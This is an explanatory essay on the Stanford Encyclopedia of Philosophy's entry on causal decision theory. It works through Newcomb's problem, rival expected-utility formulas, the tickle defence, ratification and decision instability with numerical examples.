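# The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's "Causal Decision Theory" entry and its treatment of Newcomb's problem

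## What the entry is and the ideas it starts from

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a theory of rational choice that says an agent should judge an option by what it would cause rather than what it is evidence for. According to its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should judge an option by how good it would be to learn that the agent had taken it. The two theories agree about nearly all everyday choices but differ on a small family of cases. The best known is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent chooses between boxes that a reliable predictor has already filled.

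*Causal Decision Theory*, an entry by the philosopher Paul Weirich in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (SEP), is a standard free introduction to the subject. The SEP is an online reference work whose authors sign their entries and revise them over the years. Its editors log every change by date in the SEP's *What's New* (2026) and archive a fixed edition each quarter, so that scholars can cite a text that will not change. Referees also contribute to entries, and Weirich thanks an anonymous one in his acknowledgments.

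Weirich is himself a participant in this debate. The Center for Philosophy of Science's *Paul Weirich*, a visitor's page at Pittsburgh last revised in 2017, describes him as a Curators' Professor at the University of Missouri and lists books on decisions and games from *Equilibrium and Rationality* (1998) to *Models of Decision-Making* (2015). The entry's bibliography has six of his works, including a 1985 paper, "Decision Instability", which is now also the title of one of the entry's sections. He writes as a causal decision theorist, and within the first page or two he states as fact what an evidential decision theorist would deny, so the entry is best read as an introduction to the theory by one of its proponents.

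It has four parts:

1. "Expected Utility" sets out the basic concepts.
2. "History" runs from Newcomb's problem through the competing formulas for CDT to the objections against it.
3. "Current Issues" covers six open topics, including how to divide up the possible states of the world, how an agent should think about her own acts, and what to do when every choice undermines itself.
4. "Related Topics and Concluding Remarks" connects the theory to work on causation and causal models.

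### The student who thinks studying is wasted effort

Weirich opens with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study.

Weirich gives no numbers, but the mistake is easier to see if we suppose that passing is worth 100 to the student and studying is worth −10.

| | He passes | He fails |
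|---|---|---|
| He studies | 90 | −10 |
| He does not study | 100 | 0 |

The columns are *states* of the world. Exactly one of them will hold, so they form a *partition*. Each act paired with a state gives an *outcome*, and the number in the cell is the outcome's *utility*, a measure of how much the student values it. Not studying is better by 10 in both columns, so decision theorists say it *dominates* studying. The student is right about that, but he mistakenly treats the state as settled, when studying changes which state is likely to hold.

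*Expected utility* repairs this. It is the average of an act's possible outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability, and the probabilities may differ from act to act. Where should they come from? Probability theory has a ready candidate in *conditional probability*: the probability of S given A is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of A. Suppose that half of all students study, that 40% of all students study and pass, and that 15% pass without studying. The probability of passing given studying is then 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the probability of passing given not studying is 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3. So:

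- Studying: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70
- Not studying: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30

Studying has a clearly higher expected utility here. Weirich adds the proviso that the better chance of passing must make up for the effort. With these utilities, studying must raise that chance by more than ten percentage points.

Another way to correct the student's reasoning is to redefine the states as "he would pass either way" (0.3), "he would pass only if he studied" (0.5) and "he would fail either way" (0.2), ignoring the possibility that studying would cause him to fail. Nothing he does now affects which of these holds. Studying yields 90, 90 and −10 in the three states, while not studying yields 100, 0 and 0. Not studying no longer dominates, because studying is far better in the second state. The expected utilities are still 70 for studying and 30 for not studying. Dominance is a safe guide only if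 the states do not depend on the act, and much of the dispute between CDT and EDT is about what "depend" should mean here.

### Causing a good outcome and being a sign of one

In the student's case, the conditional probabilities gave the right answer because studying helps people pass. Weirich then considers a coin of unknown bias. Suppose its chance of landing heads is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. Before any toss, the probability of heads is 0.5. After one toss lands heads, the probability that the next will too is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The first toss is evidence about the coin's bias but does not affect the second toss. Conditional probabilities reflect evidence whether or not one event influences the other.

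Weirich immediately concludes that a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good." He calls an act *efficacious* if it promotes a good outcome and *auspicious* if it is a sign of one. When the efficacious act differs from the auspicious one, he says the agent should choose the efficacious act. This is the central idea of CDT, and he asserts it here more than he argues for it.

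Contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, illustrate the split with a kitten on their page about CDT. In their example, a parasitic infection, toxoplasmosis, makes people enjoy petting cats. In an experiment, 20% of the people who pet a kitten have the infection, compared with 10% of those who don't, and the kitten is certified free of it. The pleasure of petting is worth 1 and the harm of infection is worth −100. Using conditional probabilities, petting scores 1 − 20 = −19 and abstaining scores −10, so an evidential decision theorist who considers nothing further would not pet the kitten. But petting this kitten cannot infect anyone. The agent's chance of already having the parasite is the same whether or not she pets it, so CDT scores petting exactly 1 higher than abstaining. Most people side with CDT here, and the page's contributors attribute its wide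 adoption to cases like this one.

Weirich's own example is less clear-cut. Two people in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, yet each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Weirich adds that the players are psychological twins who think alike and know it. If one cooperates, she can conclude that her twin does too, but her act does not cause his, since the two have no contact. Weirich concludes that not cooperating is better because it dominates cooperating.

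Dominance reasoning misled the student, but the twin is supposed to follow it. These verdicts are consistent if only *causal* dependence disqualifies a dominance argument, because studying influences the exam result while cooperating doesn't influence the other player. Someone who thinks evidential dependence matters too will reject the argument in both cases. Critics of CDT also continue to point out that twins who both cooperate do better than twins who both follow Weirich's advice.

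*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of lecture notes on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's website, counts it as an advantage of evidential decision theory that philosophers understand probabilistic independence much better than causal independence. One can check probabilistic independence by division, but causation is less clear, and Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy altogether. Weirich reports that one causal decision theorist, Brian Hedden (2023), finds the slogan about good effects slightly inaccurate, since the guiding idea is to pick options that *would have good outcomes if the agent took them*. Hedden would rename the view "counterfactual decision theory", but J. Dimitri Gallow (2024) sees no need to change the name.

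### How the entry has changed

The entry dates from October 2008. Its first publication is usually dated October 25, the tag Weirich puts on a comment about a Wikipedia link in the spring 2010 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ("as of this writing (October 25, 2008)"). He revised the text at least once between that edition and the spring 2015 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which includes works from 2012. The logs list later revisions on November 15, 2016 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016), November 6, 2020 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *New in this Archive* (2020), and October 24, 2024 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *New in this Archive* (2024). The most recent work in the current bibliography appeared online on September 10, 2024.

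The opening argument has barely changed since 2010, and the examples of the student, the coin and the twins are word for word the same, but the list of problems has grown. Section 3.6 covers cases in which each choice gives the agent evidence that another would have been better. In 2010 and 2015 it was titled "Ratification", after one proposed remedy, which is to choose an option that still looks best once you suppose that you have chosen it. It is now titled "Decision Instability", after the problem. Weirich has added a decade of criticisms and proposed repairs there, along with a single sentence on functional decision theory, the rival that many alignment researchers prefer. He also defends CDT more explicitly. In the older editions he wrote only that the theory "needs a resolution" of the problem, and he now adds that instability does not refute CDT but shows that it needs generalization.

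The other large addition is a debate about determinism. Arif Ahmed argued in 2013 that CDT goes wrong if the universe is deterministic. Roughly, an agent in such a universe could have acted otherwise only if the past or the laws of nature had been different, and causal decision theorists normally hold both fixed when they compare acts. Weirich lists four papers from 2021 to 2023 that amend CDT in response, and three replies, by James Joyce, Melissa Fusco and Calum McNamara, that defend it. He gives the whole exchange three sentences and explains little of the arguments.

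Revisions have left a few inconsistencies in the entry. Older editions gave the prizes in Newcomb's problem as the letters M and T. The current table uses dollar amounts, but the section on objections still uses the letters, and a new reader has to guess that they stand for a million and a thousand.

The entry concludes that CDT is the prevailing theory among those who distinguish it from EDT, in a sentence that has stayed the same through every revision. Weirich cites no count for this. The restriction matters because many textbooks never draw the distinction. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), for example, covers only problems in which the probabilities of the states are the same whichever option the agent chooses, and there CDT and EDT recommend the same acts. Still, people with no stake in promoting CDT agree with Weirich about its standing. The Alignment Forum's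 contributors call it academically dominant "as of 2016". Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call it "probably the most popular variant" of expected utility maximisation in a 2021 abstract reproduced in PhilArchive's *Citations of: Causal decision theory*. Their paper describes two scenarios in which an agent who follows CDT voluntarily loses money. These statements are decent evidence of CDT's reputation, but they don't show how large the majority is or whether it is right.

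### Who sends readers to it, and who argues with it

Readers interested in AI alignment can reach the entry from two pages. The page with the kitten, Arbital's *causal dt*, is an archived copy from Arbital, an earlier site of explanatory articles. It lists the SEP first among other overviews, ahead of Wikipedia and Joyce's book. The Alignment Forum's page *Causal Decision Theory*, by Fabiano, SMK and radical_negative_one, cites the entry as its first reference, for the definition of CDT. Both pages criticise CDT, which Weirich's entry defends. Fabiano and the other contributors find CDT sensible about a case much like the kitten one but unreasonable about Newcomb's problem. The kitten page presents CDT as a stage between EDT and "logical decision theory", a family that includes functional decision theory.

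Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causal models, has a different complaint. In *Causation and Decision Theory*, a working paper dated November 9, Pearl (2021) agrees with Weirich that conditional probabilities are the wrong weights. If they were right, patients would stay away from the doctor to lower the probability that they are seriously ill. Pearl says the proper weight is the probability that an outcome would follow if the agent *set* a variable to a given value, which he writes "do(X = x)". He writes that philosophers "still" seem baffled about how to define that probability, and he cites the winter 2020 edition of Weirich's entry, among other works, as evidence. He thinks causal models have settled the matter.

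A causal model is a diagram of arrows from causes to effects, with a probability for each variable given its direct causes. To work out what an act would do, one cuts the arrows leading into the act, fixes its value and recalculates the probabilities of its effects. In the kitten case, the arrow runs from infection to petting. If half of the people pet the kitten, 15% of the whole group is infected, and after the arrow is cut the probability of infection is 15% for either act. Petting therefore scores 1 − 15 = −14 and abstaining scores −15. David Lewis's account instead imagines the closest possible world where the agent acts differently. For Pearl, the advantage of causal models is that nobody has to say what "closest" means. The method also yields practical algorithms and is a more plausible description of how people store what they know about causes.

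Pearl is right that his method is a real advance in computing the weights, but it does not settle the debate that Weirich describes. Weirich had discussed causal models, citing Pearl's book, since at least the 2010 edition, and he treats a model as one way of writing down what depends on the agent's acts. An evidential decision theorist can accept every number that Pearl's method produces and still deny that we should choose by those numbers. The method also doesn't determine which causal model to use. Wolfgang Spohn, whom Weirich cites, built a model of Newcomb's problem in 2012 that separates the decision from its execution, and argued that on this model CDT recommends taking one box, whereas it is usually thought to recommend taking both. Schwarz doubts that using causal models changes the theory much. In *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, he raises three problems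 for the causal-model version of CDT and suggests that fixing them leads back to more or less what Lewis and Brian Skyrms had proposed by 1982.

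## Newcomb's problem: one box or two

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick brought it to other philosophers' attention in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed which she will do, and he put the million in the opaque box only if he expected her to take that box alone. She knows all this and knows that he is reliable. In Nozick's version, the predictor is a being who, as far as the agent knows, has never been wrong about her.

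Weirich sets out the payoffs like this:

| | He expected one box | He expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column, so it dominates. Expected utility with conditional probabilities favours one-boxing. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) gives the arithmetic:

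- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So EDT recommends one box, and it would do so even if the predictor were far less accurate. If he is right with probability r, one-boxing scores 1,000,000r and two-boxing scores 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000. As the statistician Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, one-boxing scores higher whenever r is above 0.5005. Neal disagrees with Nozick's presumption that everyone would take both boxes if r were only 0.6.

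For CDT, let p be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Nothing she does now can change what is in there, so p is the same for both options:

- One box: 1,000,000p
- Both boxes: 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing wins by $1,000 whatever p is.

Schwarz's chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds an argument for two-boxing that doesn't mention expected utility. Suppose a friend of the agent helped to fill the boxes and can signal which option would pay more. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent knows this without looking at the signal, so if she takes only one box, as EDT recommends, she does what she knows a fully informed friend would advise against.

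In one of the chapter's exercises, the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays him 100,000. According to EDT, she should pay. With a 95% reliable predictor, paying and then one-boxing has an expected value of 950,000 − 100,000 = 850,000. If she refuses, she will see the contents and take both boxes, which is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so refusing has an expected value of only 51,000. It is strange to pay so much to avoid learning something relevant to one's decision. Weirich cites a 2024 result by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information.

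Weirich's second instance of Newcomb's problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma with psychological twins, where the twin's choice plays the part of the prediction. He credits the point to Allan Gibbard and William Harper and to David Lewis. Schwarz's chapter has a version with numbers, in years of prison:

| | Partner confesses | Partner stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| You confess | −5 | 0 |
| You stay silent | −8 | −1 |

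If you are 80% confident that your partner will choose as you do, confessing scores 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4 on EDT, and silence scores 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × (−1) = −2.4, so EDT recommends silence. CDT recommends confessing, which saves you three years if your partner confesses and one if she doesn't. Weirich uses cases like this to answer people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as unrealistic, since people who think alike do exist. Neal also sides with CDT here, but notes that the usual assumptions rule out most people's actual motives.

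Nozick posed the problem to many friends and students. Almost all found the answer perfectly clear, but they split nearly evenly on what it was. In a 2020 survey of philosophers reported in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% favoured two boxes, which is CDT's answer, and 31.2% favoured one. That lead is smaller than Weirich's word "prevailing" might suggest.

### Three ways to write the causal formula

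The calculation with p was easy because anyone can see that the agent's choice doesn't affect the boxes. A general theory needs a formula that works in less obvious cases too. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing conditional probabilities with the probabilities of *subjunctive conditionals*, statements of the form "if A were done, S would be the case". Writing this as A > S, and using Σ for a sum over the states:

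EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A & S)

The statement "if I took one box, he would have expected one box" is true if and only if he did expect one box, because the prediction is in the past. Its probability is therefore p, and so is the probability of "if I took both boxes, he would have expected one box". The formula then gives the causal answer, and expected utility agrees with dominance again. Gibbard and Harper developed the proposal and published it in 1978. They called the evidential quantity an act's *value*, meaning its value as news, and kept the word *utility* for the causal one.

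Stalnaker's formula separates influence from evidence, but it has trouble with chance. If nobody tosses a coin, it may be false that it would have landed heads and also false that it would have landed tails. The two probabilities then add up to less than one, and the weighted average no longer makes sense. Brian Skyrms (1980) avoided this by separating the factors that the agent can't influence (K) from those that she may influence (C):

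EU(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | K & A) × U(C & K & A)]

In the earlier coin example, the chance of heads is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. K is this bias, and C is how the coin lands. If heads pays $10, the value of tossing is 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 5, and the calculation doesn't require saying how an untossed coin would have landed. Skyrms still uses conditional probabilities, but only with K held fixed, so the act can't count as evidence about anything in K.

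Lewis (1981) put all the causal information into the states. His states are *dependency hypotheses*, full statements of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her present acts:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K & A)

Newcomb's problem has two dependency hypotheses. On one, taking one box would get the agent $1,000,000 and taking both would get her $1,001,000. On the other, taking one box would get her nothing and taking both would get her $1,000. The student's redefined states, such as "he would pass only if he studied", were simple dependency hypotheses too. By using these hypotheses, Lewis avoids Stalnaker's conditionals and needs only one sum. His formula gives the same results as Skyrms's if one calculates U(K & A) with Skyrms's inner sum. All three formulas recommend taking both boxes, though Weirich cites a 2016 paper by Adam Bales on special cases where the versions of CDT can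 differ.

### Why the choice of columns should not matter

Lewis's formula only works with the right states. Weirich shows why with a second table for the same problem:

| | The prediction is right | The prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The four outcomes are the same as before, but neither row dominates. Suppose someone gives "right" a probability of 0.99 for both acts and uses the simple formula Σ P(S) × U(A & S). One-boxing scores 990,000 and two-boxing scores 11,000, so the formula recommends taking one box. With the original columns, the same formula recommends taking both. Lewis noticed an even worse case, in which the states are "she ends up with $1,000,000", "she ends up with $1,000" and so on. Each state then fixes the payoff, so every act gets the same score.

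Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, compare the two tables and conclude that the agent must determine the causal structure before trusting either. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no influence on the contents, and only the opaque box if they couldn't rule such influence out. CDT can agree. If the agent assigns probability c to the hypothesis that her choice fixes the contents, one-boxing gains $999,000 if the hypothesis is true and loses $1,000 if it is false, so it is the better choice once c exceeds one in a thousand. Some people drawn to one box may not believe the stipulation that the choice has no influence.

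Lewis's own remedy was to allow only dependency hypotheses as states. Weirich wants a formula that is *partition invariant*, meaning that it gives an act the same expected utility under every partition. Otherwise different acts could come out best under different accurate tables, and "too many acts have the same credential." He shows that Stalnaker's formula passes the test on the second table. "If I took one box, the prediction would be right" is true exactly if the predictor expected one box, so its probability is p. For two-boxing, "right" has probability 1 − p and "wrong" has probability p:

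- One box: p × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: (1 − p) × 1,000 + p × 1,001,000 = 1,000,000p + 1,000

These are the scores that CDT gave with the original columns.

As of August 2026, the last line of the calculation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has a misprint, $1,000,000 where the table requires $1,001,000. The spring 2010 edition has the correct sum, with letters for the amounts, so the misprint presumably came in when dollar figures replaced the letters. It cuts two-boxing's lead from $1,000 to $1,000 × (1 − p), where p is the agent's probability that the million is there. Two-boxing still comes out ahead unless p is 1, but a reader who checks the arithmetic will find that it doesn't match the table.

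The original poster of *Decision theory and partition dependence*, a thread on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with alignment researchers, was confused by this part of the entry. They had read that CDT can give different answers under different partitions, but the entry seemed to prove the opposite. A commenter explained that the proof concerns a formula built to be invariant, and called the entry's emphasis on invariance "slightly perverse". The commenter thought the difference was cosmetic because CDT needs somebody to specify what the act can and can't affect, either by choosing the states or by assigning probabilities to the conditionals.

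The commenter is right that invariance doesn't remove the need for causal judgment. But invariance matters for Weirich's purpose, since he wants "it maximizes expected utility" to explain why an act is rational, and that is a poor explanation if it depends on how someone drew the decision table. He could have avoided the confusion by working out the formula that fails before the one that succeeds. The commenter also complained that the entry never gives axioms for the probabilities of conditionals, and a reader who wants to apply Stalnaker's formula to a new case will need them.

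### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells defended EDT but argued in the early 1980s that, properly applied, it recommends taking both boxes. On his account, the prediction and the choice match because an earlier fact about the agent causes both. Eells assumed that if she is rational, this common cause affects her choice only through her beliefs and desires. She can know these by introspection, and once she does, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. If q is the probability of the million given what she knows about herself, one-boxing scores 1,000,000q on EDT and two-boxing scores 1,000,000q + 1,000.

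The name comes from medical examples like the kitten case. Suppose a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. In Schwarz's chapter, smoking is worth 1, cancer is worth −10, and the probability of cancer is 80% for smokers and 20% for others. Smoking then scores −7 under EDT and abstaining scores −2, so EDT recommends abstaining. But suppose the gene leads people to smoke by giving them a craving (the "tickle"), and the agent notices it. If, say, 70% of people with the craving get cancer whether or not they smoke, smoking scores −6 and abstaining −7, so EDT recommends smoking, as CDT does. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, compares taking the craving into account to a statistician holding a confounding variable fixed. In his view, sophisticated versions of EDT work by imitating causal reasoning, which makes them look less parsimonious than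 Eells hoped.

Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent who knows her own mind, but thought that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. They may not know how strong their desires are until they act. Paul Horwich objected that an agent could know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice, so her choice could still be evidence.

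Skyrms raised a deeper problem by asking how the agent finishes deliberating. EDT favours one box as long as the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.1 percentage points, because 0.1% of a million dollars is $1,000. Suppose she starts out undecided, with a large gap between the two probabilities, and leans towards one box. As she becomes surer of what she will do, her choice gives her less new evidence about the million, and the gap shrinks. If it fell below 0.1 points, two boxes would look better and she would lean back towards them. So she gets stuck where the gap is exactly 0.1 points, nearly sure that she will one-box but never fully decided. One-boxing is still wrong according to CDT, so the two theories continue to disagree.

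Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the agent has no reason to stop thinking when the options are tied, because her choice is still correlated with the contents of the box and she therefore has more to learn about herself. In Skyrms's model, the gap depends only on how sure she is of her choice. Huttegger lets it keep shrinking as she reflects, even while the options are tied. The tie then breaks in favour of two boxes, and she ends up certain that she will take both, though she may lean towards one box for a while first.

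Huttegger acknowledges that if the agent believes the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions, the gap may never close, and EDT may still recommend one box. He says such an agent doesn't see herself as acting with "integrity", because she thinks something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule affects what she does.

This is a serious limit, because the predictor in these stories usually knows more than the agent. In Schwarz's version, for example, a demon scans the agent's brain the night before. Neal's definition of Newcomb's problem even requires that nothing the agent knows about herself should change her confidence that the prediction matches her choice. On that definition, an agent with a good enough tickle isn't facing Newcomb's problem, and the defence doesn't help EDT with the agents who are.

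### If you're so rational, why aren't you rich?

Weirich says the main reason people give for one-boxing is that one-boxers do better. Imagine a thousand people who take one box and a thousand who take both, with a 99% reliable predictor:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

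One-boxers are ninety times richer on average. But among people with a full box, two-boxers got $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the same is true among people with an empty box. Both comparisons are correct, and the dispute is about which one measures how well people chose.

Weirich replies that the problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. This is fair as a defence, because the objection assumes that rational people always do better on average, and a causal decision theorist can deny that. If an eccentric paid people to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, the believers would get rich, but their belief would still be wrong. However, everyone already agrees on what makes a belief about arithmetic correct, while EDT and CDT differ on what makes a choice rational. Calling one-boxers irrational therefore assumes CDT, so the reply begs the question if Weirich means it as an argument *for* two-boxing.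 To support two-boxing, he needs the dominance argument or something like the informed friend.

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a fuller version of the reply. People who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but flying business class won't make anyone rich. Similarly, the successful one-boxers are rich because they were lucky to face a full box, and they left $1,000 behind. The comparison is of limited help, because EDT wouldn't recommend business class either. Travellers already know roughly how much money they have, so flying business class gives them no evidence about their wealth, but the agent in front of the boxes doesn't know whether she is one of the lucky people.

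If the predictor is perfect, nobody leaves with $1,001,000 or with nothing, and some philosophers conclude that the agent is just choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Weirich calls this an oversimplification, because an agent who takes the million would still have done better by taking both boxes. His objection depends on what would have happened if she had acted differently, which EDT does not take into account. He concedes that a rational person would prepare for the problem by becoming disposed to one-box, but holds that one-boxing itself is still irrational.

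### Does it matter how the predictor does it?

Philosophers have gone 57 years without a consensus, and Neal thinks they should ask how the predictor could actually work. A moderately accurate predictor would need only statistics. Suppose 80% of participants belong to a group in which 5% of people take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. A predictor who guesses "two boxes" for everyone in the larger group and "one box" for everyone in the smaller will be right about 73% of the one-boxers and 89% of the two-boxers. That accuracy is easily enough for EDT to recommend one box, as long as the participants don't know too much about the method. Neal expects readers to find it obvious that they should take both boxes here, since their choice can only indicate which group they were already in.

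The right choice may not be so obvious to everyone. Neal discusses a 1992 experiment in which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices with high accuracy, and 65% took one box. The program didn't exist and the stakes were about a dollar, so the result is weak evidence about what people would do for a million. Shafir and Tversky suspected that uncertainty itself leads people to take one box, because many of their participants also cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma when they didn't know the other player's move but defected once they knew it, whatever it was.

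Neal reaches the opposite verdict about a nearly perfect predictor. He argues that a predictor could be so accurate only by simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. If such a simulation is conscious, as a functionalist about the mind would say, someone deciding between the boxes can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice *causes* the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and wants the real participant to get as much money as possible. One-boxing then has an even chance of causing a gain of at least $999,000 and an even chance of costing $1,000, so CDT recommends one box.

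Neal concludes that CDT is right about both kinds of predictor. An evidential decision theorist can accept the second verdict but reject the first, which depends on an intuition that one-boxers say they don't share. The second verdict also has a drawback, as Neal recognises, because if the chooser might be the simulation, her choice might affect what is in the box, which the original problem was supposed to exclude.

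## Death in Damascus: when every choice looks wrong once made

In Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice is stable because taking two boxes comes out $1,000 ahead whatever the agent expects herself to do. Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper also describes a case in which CDT's advice keeps changing. They took it from an old story, which Schwarz retells in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. A man meets Death at a market in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man rides all night to Aleppo to hide, and finds Death waiting there. Death explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

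To turn this into a decision problem, suppose the man knows that Death has already predicted where he will be, and that nothing he does now can change where Death will wait. Death is right 90% of the time, whichever city the man chooses. Survival is worth 1 and death 0. Let d be the man's probability that he will stay in Damascus. The probability that Death will be in Damascus is then 0.9d + 0.1(1 − d) = 0.1 + 0.8d, so the two options score:

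- Staying: 0.9 − 0.8d
- Fleeing: 0.1 + 0.8d

If he is fairly sure that he will flee, with d = 0.1, staying scores 0.82 and fleeing 0.18. If he therefore decides to stay and becomes fairly sure that he will, with d = 0.9, the scores swap. The two scores are equal only at d = 0.5. This problem doesn't arise under EDT, where both cities score 0.1 and either choice is equally good.

A fair coin would help him if he could use it to choose a city and Death couldn't predict how it would land. Flipping it would give him a 0.5 chance of survival wherever Death is. If Death is equally likely to wait in either city when he foresees a flip, then once the man has decided to flip, staying and fleeing also each give him a 0.5 chance, so he has no reason to change his mind. Flipping is therefore a *self-ratifying option*, because it still has the highest expected utility once he supposes that he has chosen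 it. Weirich mentions only the assumption that Death can't predict the coin, but the even split matters too. If Death waited in Damascus for 60% of coin-flippers, fleeing would give a man who had decided to flip a 0.6 chance of survival, and flipping would not be self-ratifying.

Weirich connects this to game theory. In Matching Pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the sides match and the other wins if they don't. If each is good at predicting the other, each is in the man's position, and flipping the coins solves the problem for both. The pair of flips is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

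But a decision-maker may have no coin, or may have to pay to use one. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) responds to such cases with functional decision theory, while most other replies stay closer to CDT.

### Ratification

The idea of restricting choice to self-ratifying options came from Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the classic statement of EDT. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, examples like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that the best act isn't always the one with the highest evidential score, and he wanted to deal with them inside his own system. His test works like this:

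1. The agent supposes that she has finally decided on some act.
2. She works out what probabilities she would then have.
3. She uses them to score every act, including those she decided against.
4. Her decision is *ratifiable* if the act she decided on comes out top.

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has decided to take one box, and the predictor is 99% reliable. She is now 99% sure that the million is there. If the prediction matches her decision rather than her final movement, grabbing both boxes at the last moment would not be evidence of an empty box. Taking one box then has an expected payoff of 990,000 and taking both has 991,000, so her decision is not ratifiable. If she has instead decided to take both, the expected payoffs are 10,000 for one box and 11,000 for both. Only the decision to take both boxes is ratifiable, so Jeffrey's version of EDT agrees with CDT.

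The result depends on that assumption about slips. If the predictor foresees them too, grabbing the second box is evidence that the first is empty, and the decision to take one box passes the test. Jeffrey conceded in 2004 that ratification doesn't make EDT agree with CDT in every case. James Joyce's deeper objection, from 2007, is that the motivation for the test is causal, so a theory that uses it is no longer purely evidential, even where it gives the right answer. This seems right, since the only apparent reason for an agent to score two-boxing with the probabilities that go with a decision to one-box is that her act can't change what is in the box.

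Pruss (2025), in *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing*, makes a similar argument about character. Someone who knows she has a one-boxer's character knows what the predictor foresaw, and therefore that both boxes contain money, so she should take both. As with the tickle defence, the weakness is that the predictor may know more about her than she does.

Jeffrey's test also judges a decision by the act it selects, but Weirich points out that deciding to do something can have different consequences from doing it. Driving through a flooded stretch of road may be the quickest way home, but *deciding* to drive through it may leave the car under water. Weirich (1985) and William Harper (1986) therefore applied the test to the act itself. The agent supposes that she performs the act and asks whether it still has the highest expected utility by CDT's formula. In the Damascus case, neither act passes.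 Supposing the man stays, staying has an expected utility of 0.1 and fleeing 0.9. Supposing he flees, the values are reversed.

### Egan's assassin

In 2007 Andy Egan argued that CDT's advice in some of these cases is plainly wrong. In one, an assassin is deciding whether to shoot. He may have a brain lesion that ruins his aim, and shooting would be evidence that he has it. Suppose a hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and refraining 0, and he misses if and only if he has the lesion. The probability of the lesion is 0.9 if he shoots and 0.2 if he refrains. He initially gives himself a 10% chance of shooting, so his probability for the lesion is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27.

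| | Probability of lesion | Value of shooting | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the outset | 0.27 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Supposing that he shoots | 0.9 | −8 | 0 |
| Supposing that he refrains | 0.2 | 6 | 0 |

CDT's usual formulas use the top row, so under them he should shoot. Egan says this ignores the evidence he would get by shooting.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Weirich replies that Egan's cases count against using the same information for every option "and not against causal decision theory". He says that versions of CDT with ratification "are innocent of the charges". These versions do take the evidence into account, because ratification rules out shooting, which is worth −8 on the supposition that the assassin shoots. But ratification also rules out refraining, because shooting is worth 6 on the supposition that he refrains. So if the assassin ought to refrain,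 ratification doesn't yield that answer.

Egan's case also counts against the formulas of Lewis and Skyrms, which the entry presents as versions of CDT. Weirich's claim is true only if "causal decision theory" means the general idea that causal dependence should guide choice. He partly concedes this when he says that ratification "is not a complete response" to decision instability, and that how to choose when no option is self-ratifying is an open problem.

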